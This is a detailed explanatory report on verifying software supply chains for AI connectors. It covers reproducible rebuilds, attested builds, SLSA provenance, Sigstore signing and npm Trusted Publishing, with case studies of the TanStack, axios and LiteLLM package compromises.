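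Two tools, Google's OSS Rebuild and Oracle's Macaron, try to rebuild PyPI packages without help from the packages' authors. Google launched OSS Rebuild in 2025 for popular packages on PyPI, npm and Rust's registry, and publishes signed records of the rebuilds that succeed. Each tool searches for a package's repository, picks the commit the release was built from, works out how to build it, and runs the build in a container. Both try to produce a wheel, an archive of files ready to copy into place, which is what most users install.

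In July 2026 Dietrich, White and two co-authors published the most detailed test of both. They took up to five recent releases of each of 2,500 highly ranked packages, which came to 12,180 releases after they removed duplicates. Of these, 1,731 contained compiled components, which neither tool rebuilds, and the other 10,449, from 2,130 packages, were "pure Python". The rebuilds took about 24 days on one Apple computer and produced 1.8 terabytes of data. The team ran OSS Rebuild locally, so the results measure the tool and not Google's published service.

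Macaron rebuilt 7,106 of the pure Python releases (68.0%) and OSS Rebuild rebuilt 5,908 (56.5%). Together they rebuilt 7,948 (76%), including 5,066 that both rebuilt.

The failures often had little to do with the packages' quality. Macaron's most common problem, in 42% of its failures, was that it couldn't identify the repository. OSS Rebuild failed to identify or fetch the right commit in a quarter of its own failures. In another 23%, the build ran but the expected wheel didn't appear. In 343 cases, OSS Rebuild stopped because the spelling of the package's name differed slightly from the expected one, as with Pygments, where the only difference was a capital letter. Better tools could fix many of these failures without changes by the packages' authors.

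The researchers then tested whether the tools had used the right source by comparing each Python file in the published wheel with its counterpart in the repository, ignoring comments and layout. The code matched for 5,960 of Macaron's rebuilds (83.9%) and 5,541 of OSS Rebuild's (93.8%). The other rebuilds didn't necessarily use the wrong source, because a build can legitimately generate or rewrite Python files, and sometimes there was no published wheel to compare.

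Most rebuilds were not identical to the published file. Macaron reproduced 1,092 wheels byte for byte (15.4% of its rebuilds), and OSS Rebuild reproduced 1,131 (19.1%). A company that treated every mismatch as a possible attack would have received 4,777 alerts from OSS Rebuild alone. Dietrich and White expect engineers to stop reading the alerts in that case, and a real attack would be easy to miss among thousands of false alarms.

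A tool called daleq4py tests whether the rebuilt and released wheels are equivalent. It converts each wheel into a list of facts about its contents, removes differences that cannot affect how the package behaves, and compares what is left. Most of the variation was in the files that describe the package. One of these names the tool that built the wheel and that tool's version. Another lists the digest of every other file, so a harmless change to any file also changes this list. The test ignores the builder's name if it is on a list of known tools, and ignores the digest list because it computes the digests itself. It also ignores differences in line endings, comments in Python code, and which folder holds the licence. Any other change to the code still counts as a difference. The tool records the rules it applied for each decision so a person can check them.

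The test accepted 3,588 of Macaron's 5,960 rebuilds with matching source (60.2%) and 4,374 of OSS Rebuild's 5,541 (78.9%). The 15.4% and 19.1% are shares of all rebuilds, so the comparable figures are 50.5% and 74.0%.

The table follows 100 typical releases from the original 12,180 through the same stages, rounded to whole numbers.

| Out of 100 popular releases | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
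| Pure Python, so the tool can attempt a rebuild | 86 | 86 |
| Tool produces a wheel | 58 | 49 |
| Python source matches the published wheel | 49 | 45 |
| Source matches and the wheels pass the equivalence test | 29 | 36 |
| Wheels identical byte for byte | 9 | 9 |

If a company used OSS Rebuild on all 100 packages, it would learn nothing about 51 of them, because 14 contain compiled code and 37 fail to build. Of the 49 that build, 9 are identical to the published file. Without the equivalence test, someone would have to investigate the other 40 or so. With it, about 13 remain. Ten of these have matching source but a wheel that differs for unexplained reasons, and 3 have source that the researchers could not match. A company with a few dozen Python connectors and dependencies could feasibly investigate that many.

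The equivalence test still relies on judgement, because the researchers checked its rules by careful reading rather than machine proof. A rule that discarded too much could hide an attack. The researchers also measured only how many mismatches the test clears, not how many tampered packages it catches. But the rules cover a narrow set of descriptive files, and the test does not discard changes like the attack on ultralytics, which added working code to the package. The larger gap is the 51 releases that nobody could check.

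### Attested builds

Some programs' builds still differ after every attempt to make them identical. For these programs, an attested build provides evidence about the first build in place of a second one. The vendor compiles the program inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the area's memory so that the machine's operating system and administrators can't read it. It also detects attempts to alter the memory from outside. It measures the software that starts there and signs a report of the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip maker, AMD or Intel.

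*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins, Mayrhofer and Beresford, 2025) sets out the general design. A small trusted program inside the protected area first records a digest of the source code. It then runs the project's build in a sandbox, records a digest of the finished artifact, and has the hardware sign both digests along with the measurement of the protected area. The sandbox is needed because a build runs code from the project and its dependencies, which might otherwise interfere with the trusted program. The paper reports that the prototype added 42 seconds to the start of a build and about 14% to its duration, and that it built complex programs such as the Clang compiler without changes.

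Kettle is an open source implementation of the same idea from the company Confidential.ai. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe how it works:

1. The developer fixes every dependency to an exact version and digest, and requests a build of a particular commit.
2. The host machine starts a fresh virtual machine in the protected area, and the processor measures everything that loads, including Kettle.
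3. Kettle fetches the source and dependencies, checks them against the recorded digests, and runs the build.
4. Kettle writes a document that lists the inputs, the tools and the digest of each output.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the digest of that document.

A customer then checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the measurement belongs to a known release of Kettle, that the document matches the digest in the report, and that the downloaded artifact matches the digest in the document. These checks take moments and require no rebuild. If someone swaps the artifact after the build or edits the document, one of the digests won't match.

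The measurement is useful only if the customer knows what value to expect. Hugenroth and colleagues recommended using a reproducible build to establish the first trustworthy value, but left that work for later. Confidential.ai has done it by making Kettle and its virtual machine image reproducible, so anyone can rebuild them and calculate the expected measurement. The method therefore still needs a reproducible build, but only of Kettle and its image, not of every program Kettle compiles.

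Kettle also supports secret source code. The developer can wait until the virtual machine has proved that it is a genuine copy of Kettle, then send the code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. A vendor of closed software could use this to show which commit it built. Its customers still couldn't read that commit, so the evidence would protect them only against a compromised build machine.

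Arko and Asad work for the company that makes Kettle, but they acknowledge its limits. The host can always refuse to run a build. The protections don't cover physical tampering with the machine, and information can leak through side channels, such as how long operations take. Several safeguards inside the virtual machine, including the sandbox that Hugenroth and colleagues considered essential, are planned but not yet in place. For now, Kettle's record-keeping and the project's own build scripts share one virtual machine. For a customer mainly worried about a malicious dependency, that weakness matters more than the strength of the hardware signature.

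In 2025, academic teams published several physical attacks, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeated the protections of current Intel and AMD processors. The attacks required physical access to the machine and equipment costing from about $50 to under $1,000. TEE.fail also recovered keys that the hardware uses to sign its reports. With such a key, an attacker could sign convincing evidence for a build that never took place in a protected area.

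How much this matters depends on whom the customer distrusts. An attested build remains a strong defence against a remote intruder like the one at SolarWinds, who had no physical access to the servers. It is much weaker against a dishonest vendor who owns the build machine and can open its case. A reproducible build protects against both, because the customer can rebuild the software on their own hardware.

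In a research proposal, Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus of KTH in Stockholm run the compiler inside a system that produces a mathematical proof that a particular compiler turned particular source code into a particular program. Customers would check this proof instead of the chip maker's signature. The approach would need neither a second build nor trusted hardware.

### What a matching rebuild can't reveal

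A rebuild compares a program with its source, so anything harmful in the source appears in both the rebuilt and released programs. Part of the xz backdoor was only in the release archives, so a rebuild from the public repository would have differed from the release, while a rebuild from the archives would have reproduced the backdoor. Debian's 98% therefore refers to packages that match Debian's own copies of the source, which may differ from the original developers' public repositories. For a connector, the reviewer should rebuild from a repository commit that somebody has read.

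Matching digests also don't rule out a compromised dependency, because the vendor and the reviewer may have downloaded the same bad package. Attested builds have this limit too. Kettle's record would list the package and its version, which would help people find every program that includes it afterwards, but it wouldn't stop the build.

Build tools can also be compromised. In a 1984 lecture, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to certain programs and adds the same ability to every new copy of itself. The source code of the programs and the compiler would not reveal the backdoor. A vendor and a reviewer who both used that compiler would produce identical, compromised files. In a paper that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in June, Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki make this criticism of reproducible builds and propose recording which files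 a build actually reads.

Diverse double-compiling is a long-standing defence against backdoors in compilers. Programmers compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no backdoor, the final output is identical to it. The check would miss a backdoor only if the unrelated compiler contained the same one. Laurent Huberdeau's recent thesis starts further back, with a C compiler that can build itself from readable text using only a standard command shell. A customer choosing a connector doesn't need to repeat any of this, since a compromised compiler would affect far more than connectors. But the risk is a good reason to rebuild with a compiler from a different source than the vendor's, where the language allows it.

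The last limit is that someone has to do the rebuild and publish the result. In 2025 Méndez Veiga and Hänggi found very few independent verifiers, and knew of no package manager or app store that used their results. This has begun to change. Besides Debian's new rule, developers have demonstrated a Debian system that installs a package only if two independent rebuilders confirm it and all its dependencies. IzzyOnDroid, another source of Android apps, has added an independent builder and now has reproducible builds for two thirds of its apps. At least one app store program can be set to accept only those apps.

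These efforts mostly cover Linux distributions and Android, whereas connectors come from npm, PyPI, container registries and vendors' own download pages. OSS Rebuild covers some popular npm and PyPI packages. For a vendor's prebuilt program, a customer will often have to run the first independent rebuild or pay someone to run it. An engineer can rebuild one small Go program in an afternoon if the vendor names the commit, the compiler version and the build options. If the vendor leaves any of those out, the engineer has to guess, and a mismatch may mean only that the guess was wrong.

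## Checking signatures and build provenance

Few customers will rebuild every connector, and even fewer will rebuild every update. Some vendors publish build provenance, a signed record of the source, build system and inputs that produced an artifact. Checking it takes a few minutes and doesn't require a second build, but the customer has to trust the build system that wrote the record.

### What the record contains

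Most provenance follows two open specifications, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). In-toto is a general format for signed statements about software. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) describe a statement as having one or more subjects (files identified by digest), a type, and claims about the files. SLSA defines the claims that a build record should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the builder's identity, the build instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the digests of dependencies.

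Many projects build on GitHub Actions, which runs their build scripts, called workflows, on GitHub's machines. For a release built there, a customer would use the fields as follows.

| Field | Contents | What the customer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact digest | SHA-256 digest of each file the build produced | Computes the digest of the downloaded file and compares |
| Repository and commit | Address of the source and the exact revision | Confirms that the repository is the publisher's and that somebody has read this revision |
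| Build system | The service that ran the build | Rejects a build from an unfamiliar service |
| Workflow | The script that ran, and its branch or tag | Confirms that it is the project's usual release script, running on a release branch or tag |
| Inputs | Build parameters and digests of dependencies, as far as the build system recorded them | Looks for unusual settings, and later searches for packages that turn out to be harmful |

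The commit in the provenance connects the artifact to the code that a reviewer has read, but it can be slightly wrong. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, RubyGems and Rust's registry, crates.io. When they investigated why some rebuilds differed from the published file, they found cases like freezegun's, where the provenance listed the commit that started the release process instead of the later one that the workflow published from. A reviewer who finds an unexpected commit should check the commits just after it before suspecting an attack.

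The inputs are usually the least detailed part of a provenance record. In the same investigation, the most common cause of a mismatch was a different version of a build tool or dependency, which a complete list of inputs would have resolved. Packages with provenance were much easier to rebuild than those without it, but mainly because the projects that adopt provenance also have tidier builds. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the recorded commit, using the commit raised the share that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points.

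### How Sigstore signs it

Signing software used to mean guarding a private key for years. Sigstore, a free public signing service, uses keys that last only a few minutes. npm has used it for provenance since 2023 and PyPI since 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). For a release built on GitHub Actions, signing goes like this:

1. GitHub gives the running workflow an identity token, a short signed message that contains the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag.
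2. The signing software creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
4. The software signs the provenance with the private key, then discards the key.
5. It submits the signature to Sigstore's transparency log, a public, append-only record that anyone can search.

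By the time a customer checks the signature, the certificate has expired, but a trusted timestamp shows that the software was signed while the certificate was valid. There is no long-lived key for an attacker to steal afterwards. An attacker who signs in a project's name leaves an entry in a public log, where the project can find it. Someone has to monitor the log, though, because it accepts an attacker's entries as well as legitimate ones.

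Kainan and Hershman note that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced exactly this record, but not that the record is complete or that its claims are true.

### The SLSA levels

SLSA grades builds by how hard their provenance is to fake. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. The vendor doesn't have to sign it, so this level is better at catching mistakes than attacks. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the provenance, so a developer can't just write it on a laptop.

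Level 3 adds isolation between builds. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the levels, requires that a build on a Level 3 platform be unable to put false entries into a cache that another build uses, access the key that signs the provenance, or affect the environment of a later build.

At Level 2 the customer has to trust every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 they mainly have to trust the platform. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2. A project on GitHub can currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that someone else wrote, but the customer then has to trust whoever controls that workflow. An attested build also reduces how much the customer has to trust the platform's operator.

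The build levels don't cover the quality of the source. If a maintainer approves a harmful change, a Level 3 platform will build it correctly and issue valid provenance for it. SLSA has since added a separate Source Track, which records how a commit entered the repository, including whether the project's review rules were in force.

### Checking a release

The open source program argocd-agent links a company's server clusters to a central deployment system, so customers run it in much the same position as a connector. Its documentation, argocd-agent's *Verifying Release Artifacts*, gives a typical procedure for a downloaded program:

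1. Download the program and the attestation file from the same release. An attestation is a signed statement, in this case the provenance.
2. Run slsa-verifier, a free tool, on both files, and specify the expected repository and version tag.
3. Check that the tool reports a pass, and note the builder and commit that it prints.

The customer should compare the commit in the last step with the version that reviewers read. For container images, argocd-agent's instructions use Sigstore's cosign tool. The command specifies that the signer's identity must come from GitHub and match the release workflow in the project's repository, running on a version tag. The customer should then install the image by the digest they checked, not by its version label.

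These commands specify so much because anyone can obtain a valid signature. An attacker can create a repository, build malware in it and receive genuine provenance that correctly names the attacker's repository. A tool that only checks whether a valid signature exists will accept the file. Checking the repository isn't enough either, because a person with access to the right one may be able to add another workflow or run one from an unprotected branch, so argocd-agent's command also specifies the workflow file and requires a version tag.

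An automatic check can also be too strict. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, compared the signing identity of successive releases in packages from several registries. Of 165 packages with at least two such releases, 125 would have raised an alert at some point, mostly because the identity includes the tag, which changes with each version. When he ignored branches and tags, the number fell to 23. He recommends requiring the same repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and checking the branch only for projects that release from particular branches.

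argocd-agent's releases also include a file of checksums, but an attacker who can replace the program on the release page can replace that file too. They couldn't make a matching attestation without also running code under the project's own workflow. GitHub offers another signed record, which GitHub's *gh release verify* describes: a statement by GitHub about a release, with the digest of each file in it. It is useful for detecting a file that someone has swapped, but a customer still needs the build provenance to learn where the file came from.

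### Go's checksum database

OpenAI's tunnel client is written in Go, whose tools check a different public record by default. When the go command first downloads a given version of a public package, it computes the digest and compares it with an entry in a database that Google runs. It then saves the digest in a file called go.sum, and later downloads have to match it.

The Go checksum database is a transparency log, so Google, which runs it, can't change an old entry or show one user a different history without risking discovery. If somebody moves a version label such as v1.4 to different code after the database has recorded it, the go command will reject the new code.

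Go's checksum database guarantees that everyone gets the same code for a given version, even if that code was malicious from the start. The database doesn't record who wrote the code, and it covers source packages, not finished programs. Customers who compile OpenAI's client get this protection for its public Go dependencies, while those who download the finished program get it only indirectly, if OpenAI's own build used the check.

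### Trusted Publishing

Stealing a publishing credential is one of the simplest ways to tamper with a package, and registries have tried to make such credentials unnecessary. npm has offered Trusted Publishing since July 2025, and PyPI and RubyGems have equivalents. According to npm's documentation, the maintainer registers a GitHub or GitLab repository and the name of a workflow file in it. When that workflow runs, npm compares its identity token with the registration and accepts the upload if they match. The credential npm issues for the workflow expires within minutes (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

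Trusted Publishing also produces provenance automatically. GitHub (2025) announced that every package published this way would include it. According to npm's documentation, however, npm generates none for packages published from a private repository, and maintainers can turn the feature off. A closed-source connector may therefore use Trusted Publishing and still have no provenance to check.

After a maintainer registers a workflow, npm still accepts tokens until the maintainer disallows them in the package's settings, and even then it accepts manual uploads from a maintainer's account. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish a total of 41 malicious releases. Disallowing tokens would have stopped the 20 releases published with a token alone, but not the other 21, for which the attackers had taken over a maintainer's whole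 account.

GitHub announced in *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (September 2026) that a package may have more than one registered workflow. Maintainers no longer need to keep a long-lived token for releases that a single workflow couldn't cover. Customers may therefore have to expect more than one legitimate workflow.

### How many releases carry provenance

The share of packages with attestations depends heavily on which packages are counted. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest releases of packages on npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io and found attestations on 2.0% to 6.6% of them, depending on the registry. Each registry contains many abandoned and experimental packages, which lower these percentages.

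Santos-Grueiro sampled only packages that had released at least four versions between April 2024 and September 2026. Of these, 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones had provenance. Across his first three samples, 40% of the PyPI packages had an attestation on at least one release. These figures are more relevant to a connector from an active vendor, and they show that missing records are still common.

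Direct downloads come with less evidence of their origin. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) examined the GitHub releases of 30 repositories and found attestations for the released files of only 7, even though half of the 30 were chosen because they were known to use attestations or SLSA tools. The true share may be higher, because some of the others publish their main artifacts on outside registries, which the study didn't check. Provenance was also rare among Java packages in 2025. *Unlocking Reproducibility* (2025) found SLSA provenance for 2 of 1,198 widely used packages on Maven Central, Java's main registry.

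Installers rarely check signatures or build provenance by default. Osorio, in *OCI Images as MCP Packaging*, compares the options for MCP servers and lists no enforcement at deployment for npm or PyPI packages. With containers, a company can install software that blocks unsigned images across its servers. Osorio works for Stacklok, whose product packages MCP servers as containers, but a company that wants automatic enforcement will still find it easier with containers. npm users can run a command that checks the signatures and provenance of installed packages, but malicious code may have run by then.

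AI coding agents make manual checks less practical. Zorz reports an estimate by Bloom Security, based on monitoring data from dozens of organisations, that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. No developer will run a verification command that often, so most of these packages will go unchecked unless the installer verifies them.

pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, comes closest. Since November 2025 it has had an optional policy that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one, for example if a package that used to carry provenance suddenly doesn't. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on.

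He also measured how often the policy blocks installs. With the policy on, pnpm couldn't install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and one legitimate release caused 14 of the 16 failures. The maintainers of semver, a tiny package that much of npm depends on, had fixed a security flaw and then published the same fix by hand for people on an older version. The second release lacked provenance, so pnpm treated it as a possible takeover. More than a third of the repositories that use the policy have exempted some releases from it.

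### When missing provenance gives an attack away

On 31 March 2026 an attacker who had taken over the lead maintainer's npm account published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. Unlike earlier releases, they had not come through Trusted Publishing, and Santos-Grueiro found that pnpm's policy would have refused both.

One of the two, version 0.30.4, would have been hard to judge even with the alert. The maintainers had published 0.30.3, on the same older line of versions, by hand and without provenance. Both releases came from the same account, and the only difference in the public records was the account's email address, which the attacker had changed. The policy would have refused both, but a developer who had already exempted the whole axios package to get past the refusal of 0.30.3 would have let the attack through.

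The policy would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases in the 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed. All 17 belonged to packages that had previously published provenance or attestations. When a package had never published either, as with the AI library LiteLLM before its compromise in 2026, the attacker's release lacked them just as the earlier releases had.

Santos-Grueiro reviewed every npm malware advisory from April 2023 to September 2026. Of 1,654 packages that attackers had compromised, 289 (17.5%) had earlier evidence whose later absence could have raised an alarm. That share depends heavily on two large campaigns, which account for about half of the 289. Without them, it falls to 9.3%. The share should rise as more projects adopt provenance.

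A careful attacker can get around the policy because it tests only whether evidence is present. By Santos-Grueiro's count, the attackers could have gotten 15 of the 17 flagged releases past it by adding evidence, in most cases provenance from a repository they controlled. A customer who required provenance from a particular repository would still have caught those. None of the attackers in the reconstructed attacks added provenance, presumably because so few installers check for it.

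### Hijacked workflows

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. The malware went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The TanStack files carried valid provenance that matched the provenance on genuine releases, so a customer who checked the repository, build system, workflow and branch would have accepted them.

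According to SLSA, the attackers planted code in a cache that TanStack's builds shared. When the genuine release workflow loaded the cache, their code ran inside the workflow, took its identity token and published the packages without forging anything. npm had told maintainers in its documentation that such tokens "cannot be extracted or reused".

Several reports at the time said the packages had SLSA Level 3 provenance. SLSA disputes this, because the platform allowed all three things that Level 3 forbids, and argues that a compliant platform would have blocked the attack. The project has an interest in defending its own levels, but the cache was central to the attack, and Level 3 prohibits shared caches of that kind. A rebuild on separate machines would also have exposed the attack.

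The one public sign of a problem was that both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. A test had caught a problem, but the packages were already out. An alert for releases from failed runs would have found this within minutes. According to SLSA, the standard tools for checking provenance don't look at whether the run succeeded.

Three weeks later, on 1 June, more than 30 npm packages from Red Hat's cloud services group appeared with credential-stealing malware. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, an attacker used a compromised maintainer account to add a fake release workflow to short-lived branches of the real repository, where the main branch's protections did not apply. npm accepted the uploads because its registration covers the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch.

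This time the provenance did contain a clue. François Proulx points out in his analysis that it correctly recorded the throwaway branch, but nobody checked. A customer who accepted only releases from the main branch or a version tag would have refused the packages. An attacker with the maintainer's account might also have been able to create a version tag, but that would have been more visible.

Similar cases have followed. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports that the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign in September to a compromised npm package with valid provenance from Trusted Publishing. Of the 4,229 malicious versions in Santos-Grueiro's full advisory survey, attackers sent only 119, across 46 packages, through the projects' own trusted publishers. As more projects stop using tokens, attackers will have more reason to target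 their publishing workflows.

### Abandoned repository names

In October 2026 Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing that left more than 1,500 packages open to takeover without any stolen credential. GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same if the owner renames or moves it, but npm stored only the name when a maintainer registered a repository. If the maintainer later abandoned that name, anyone who claimed it on GitHub could publish the package.

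Golan Myers, who worked on the research at Bloom, compared the arrangement to "a lock that checks the address on the door" (*GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, The Hacker News, 2026). The flaw affected only registrations that had never produced a release, because npm tied each registration to the permanent number at its first successful release.

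Together, the exposed packages had more than a million downloads a month. Bloom tried the attack only on its own package, and Myers told Zorz that nobody knows whether anyone had used it in a real attack. Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June. GitHub confirmed it three days later and announced the fix on 2 October. A new registration now expires after 48 hours unless the workflow publishes a release within that time. In its statement, GitHub did not say how it treated registrations that had been used to publish before the change.

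A release published this way would have carried valid provenance, with the same repository name that the maintainer had registered. A customer who compared that name with the old address would have accepted it. The permanent number would have been different, and so would the address on the publisher's current website. That is a reason to look up the expected repository on the website and not in old notes.

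### Four attacks compared

| Attack | Does provenance expose it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen publishing credential | Often, if earlier releases carried provenance and the customer requires it from the expected repository | The attacker can upload a file but can't run the project's workflow, so the record is missing or contains another repository. If the project sometimes publishes by hand, a missing record is ambiguous. |
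| Hijacked workflow | Sometimes | The project's real build system signs the malicious file. An unusual branch, as at Red Hat, gives it away only to customers who check branches. At TanStack every field was normal. |
| Malicious commit | No | The record correctly leads to the harmful source. It helps investigators find the commit afterwards, but only a reader of the code, or a rule that requires review, can stop it. |
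| Impostor project | Only if the customer already has the genuine repository's address | An impostor can build in its own repository and get valid provenance for it. The record exposes the fake when the customer compares the repository with the one on the publisher's website. |

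## Fixing the dependencies

Most of the code in a connector usually comes from its dependencies. A vendor that ships a compiled Go program, as OpenAI does, includes all of them in one file. Most connector packages on PyPI and npm contain only the connector's own files and a list of the packages it needs, which the customer's machine downloads separately. A reviewer can therefore read such a connector's source, rebuild its package and check its provenance without examining most of the code that will run.

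In September 2025 attackers published malicious versions of debug, chalk, ansi-styles and 15 other npm packages, aiming to steal cryptocurrency. None of these packages is a connector, but Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* points out that the MCP project's official TypeScript library depends on them. The company's quick scan found a significant share of npm-based MCP servers at risk, though nobody had changed the servers' own code.

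### Why a pinned connector can change

Suppose an administrator sets up an AI application to start version 1.4.2 of a Python connector with uvx, which does for Python packages what npx does for JavaScript ones. On the first launch, uvx goes through these steps:

1. It downloads version 1.4.2 of the connector from PyPI.
2. It reads the connector's list of direct dependencies, which usually gives ranges, such as "version 1.0 or later".
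3. For each dependency it picks the newest version in the range, then does the same with that package's own list, until nothing is missing.
4. It installs everything in a separate environment, saves that environment for later launches, and starts the connector.

The administrator has pinned only the result of the first step, so the result of the third depends on what PyPI offers on the day it runs. The versions stay the same while uvx reuses the saved environment, but uvx chooses them again each time it builds a new one, even though the configuration still reads 1.4.2.

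The connector's developers may keep a lock file, which lists every dependency with its exact version and digest. This protects their own builds, but people who install the published package get whatever versions its declared ranges allow, as FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) explains. Similarly, npm ignores an ordinary lock file inside a published package and follows only a shrinkwrap file, a special variant that the author must choose to publish.

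People tend to notice that dependencies have changed when something breaks. In August 2025 an MCP server for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, stopped working because uvx had fetched a newer version of the MCP library. According to a discussion in the Lean community (2025), the developer fixed it by requiring one exact version of that library. The packages that the library depends on could still change.

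Go avoids most of this. Its tools choose the lowest version that satisfies every requirement, not the newest, so compiling a given version of OpenAI's tunnel client next month will use the same dependency versions as compiling it today.

### Corelight's measurements

*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes how James Lagermann of Corelight, a network-security company, measured dependency drift on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. The configuration pinned every MCP server to an exact release, package version or Git commit, but one server still ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens, and the MCP library itself. The project had a lock file with digests, but uvx ignored it and chose versions from the declared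 ranges.

AI coding assistants start their servers often, 162 times in one week for one server. Most launches reused a saved environment. Even so, Lagermann found 19 separate builds of one unchanged release in the cache, which works out at a new build roughly every two days. The workstation's servers had considerable access, making more than 1,600 connections in one week to 11 management systems, including the firewall and the system that collects security logs.

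Lagermann then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would pull packages from a public registry, either on every launch or on each installation or image build. He told Zorz that every administrator he had spoken to was using at least one such server.

Corelight sells security products, the 35 servers are not a random sample, and the detailed measurements come from one machine. None of the 23 changed packages was reported to be malicious. But the changes come from the launcher's ordinary behaviour, so dependencies will also drift on other machines with the same set-up. The rate depends on how often those machines rebuild and how often their dependencies release new versions.

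Corelight also tested a remedy on five servers. It pinned each one to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with digests, launched the installed copy directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks the assistants started the five servers 457 times, and each server's list of installed packages still matched the one recorded on the day of installation.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

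LiteLLM is an open source library and gateway that lets a program use AI models from many providers through one interface. Many MCP servers and agent frameworks depend on it, and companies that run it as a gateway store their keys for those providers in it.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner for known software vulnerabilities, which many projects run automatically before each release. On 19 March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also moved 76 of the 77 version labels on its GitHub add-on to malicious commits, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Projects that had pinned the add-on to one of those labels received the malicious code, and only pinning it to a particular commit would have protected them.

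LiteLLM's release process ran Trivy without fixing its version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two further mistakes. Every step of the process shared one environment, and that environment held the PyPI publishing credentials as long-lived secrets. Trivy, a scanner that only needed to read files, could therefore read the credentials too, and the malicious version sent them to the attackers.

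On 24 March the attackers used the PyPI credential to upload version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM at 10:39 UTC, followed 13 minutes later by version 1.82.8. They never had to change the project's source repository. Both releases stole passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only in programs that loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for an unrelated program.

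Callum McMahon, the engineer at the AI company FutureSearch who found it, had not chosen to install LiteLLM. His code editor, Cursor, used uvx to start an MCP server called futuresearch-mcp-legacy, which depends on LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), a log of his investigation, shows that uvx downloaded version 1.82.8 as one of 77 packages at 10:58, six minutes after the upload. The project he was working in was safe because it limited LiteLLM to versions below 1.77.3, but the editor's MCP server had no such limit.

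A bug exposed the malware by making it start copies of itself until 11,000 processes had brought the laptop to a halt. McMahon forced a restart and asked Claude Code to find the cause. Claude Code first attributed the processes to its own earlier sessions, and tracing them to LiteLLM took about half an hour. McMahon reported the package to PyPI at 11:58 and published a warning minutes later. When he opened Cursor again that day, it triggered the malicious package a second time.

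The attackers also used a maintainer's GitHub account, which they controlled, to close the public report of the problem as "not planned", while 73 hijacked accounts flooded the report with comments, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026). PyPI still quarantined the package, which stopped new installations, and the project deleted both versions that afternoon.

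### How long the bad versions were available

Published accounts differ on how long the exposure lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's analysis of download records gives 46 minutes, with the quarantine at 11:25. Snyk gives about three hours, with the quarantine at about 13:38.

The two shorter figures can't be right, because McMahon's log includes a fresh download of the malicious file from PyPI at 11:58. The best figure is from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), since PyPI imposed the quarantine. It gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and 1 hour and 19 minutes from upload to the first report. If both are measured from the first upload, the first report arrived at 11:58, the same minute as McMahon's email, and the quarantine began at about 13:11.

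A customer checking old records against LiteLLM's 40-minute window would miss most of the installations. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in its 46-minute window, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. Downloads include automated builds, so the number of affected people or companies is lower. PyPI estimated from LiteLLM's usual traffic that 40 to 50% of all installations were taking the latest version without pinning a version.

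FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency, and 2,054 of them (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. Most of those set only a minimum version. Of the 283 that excluded the malicious releases, 209 required one exact version and 74 set an upper limit. The count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package, so the real number of exposed projects was higher.

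### The chance of fetching a bad release

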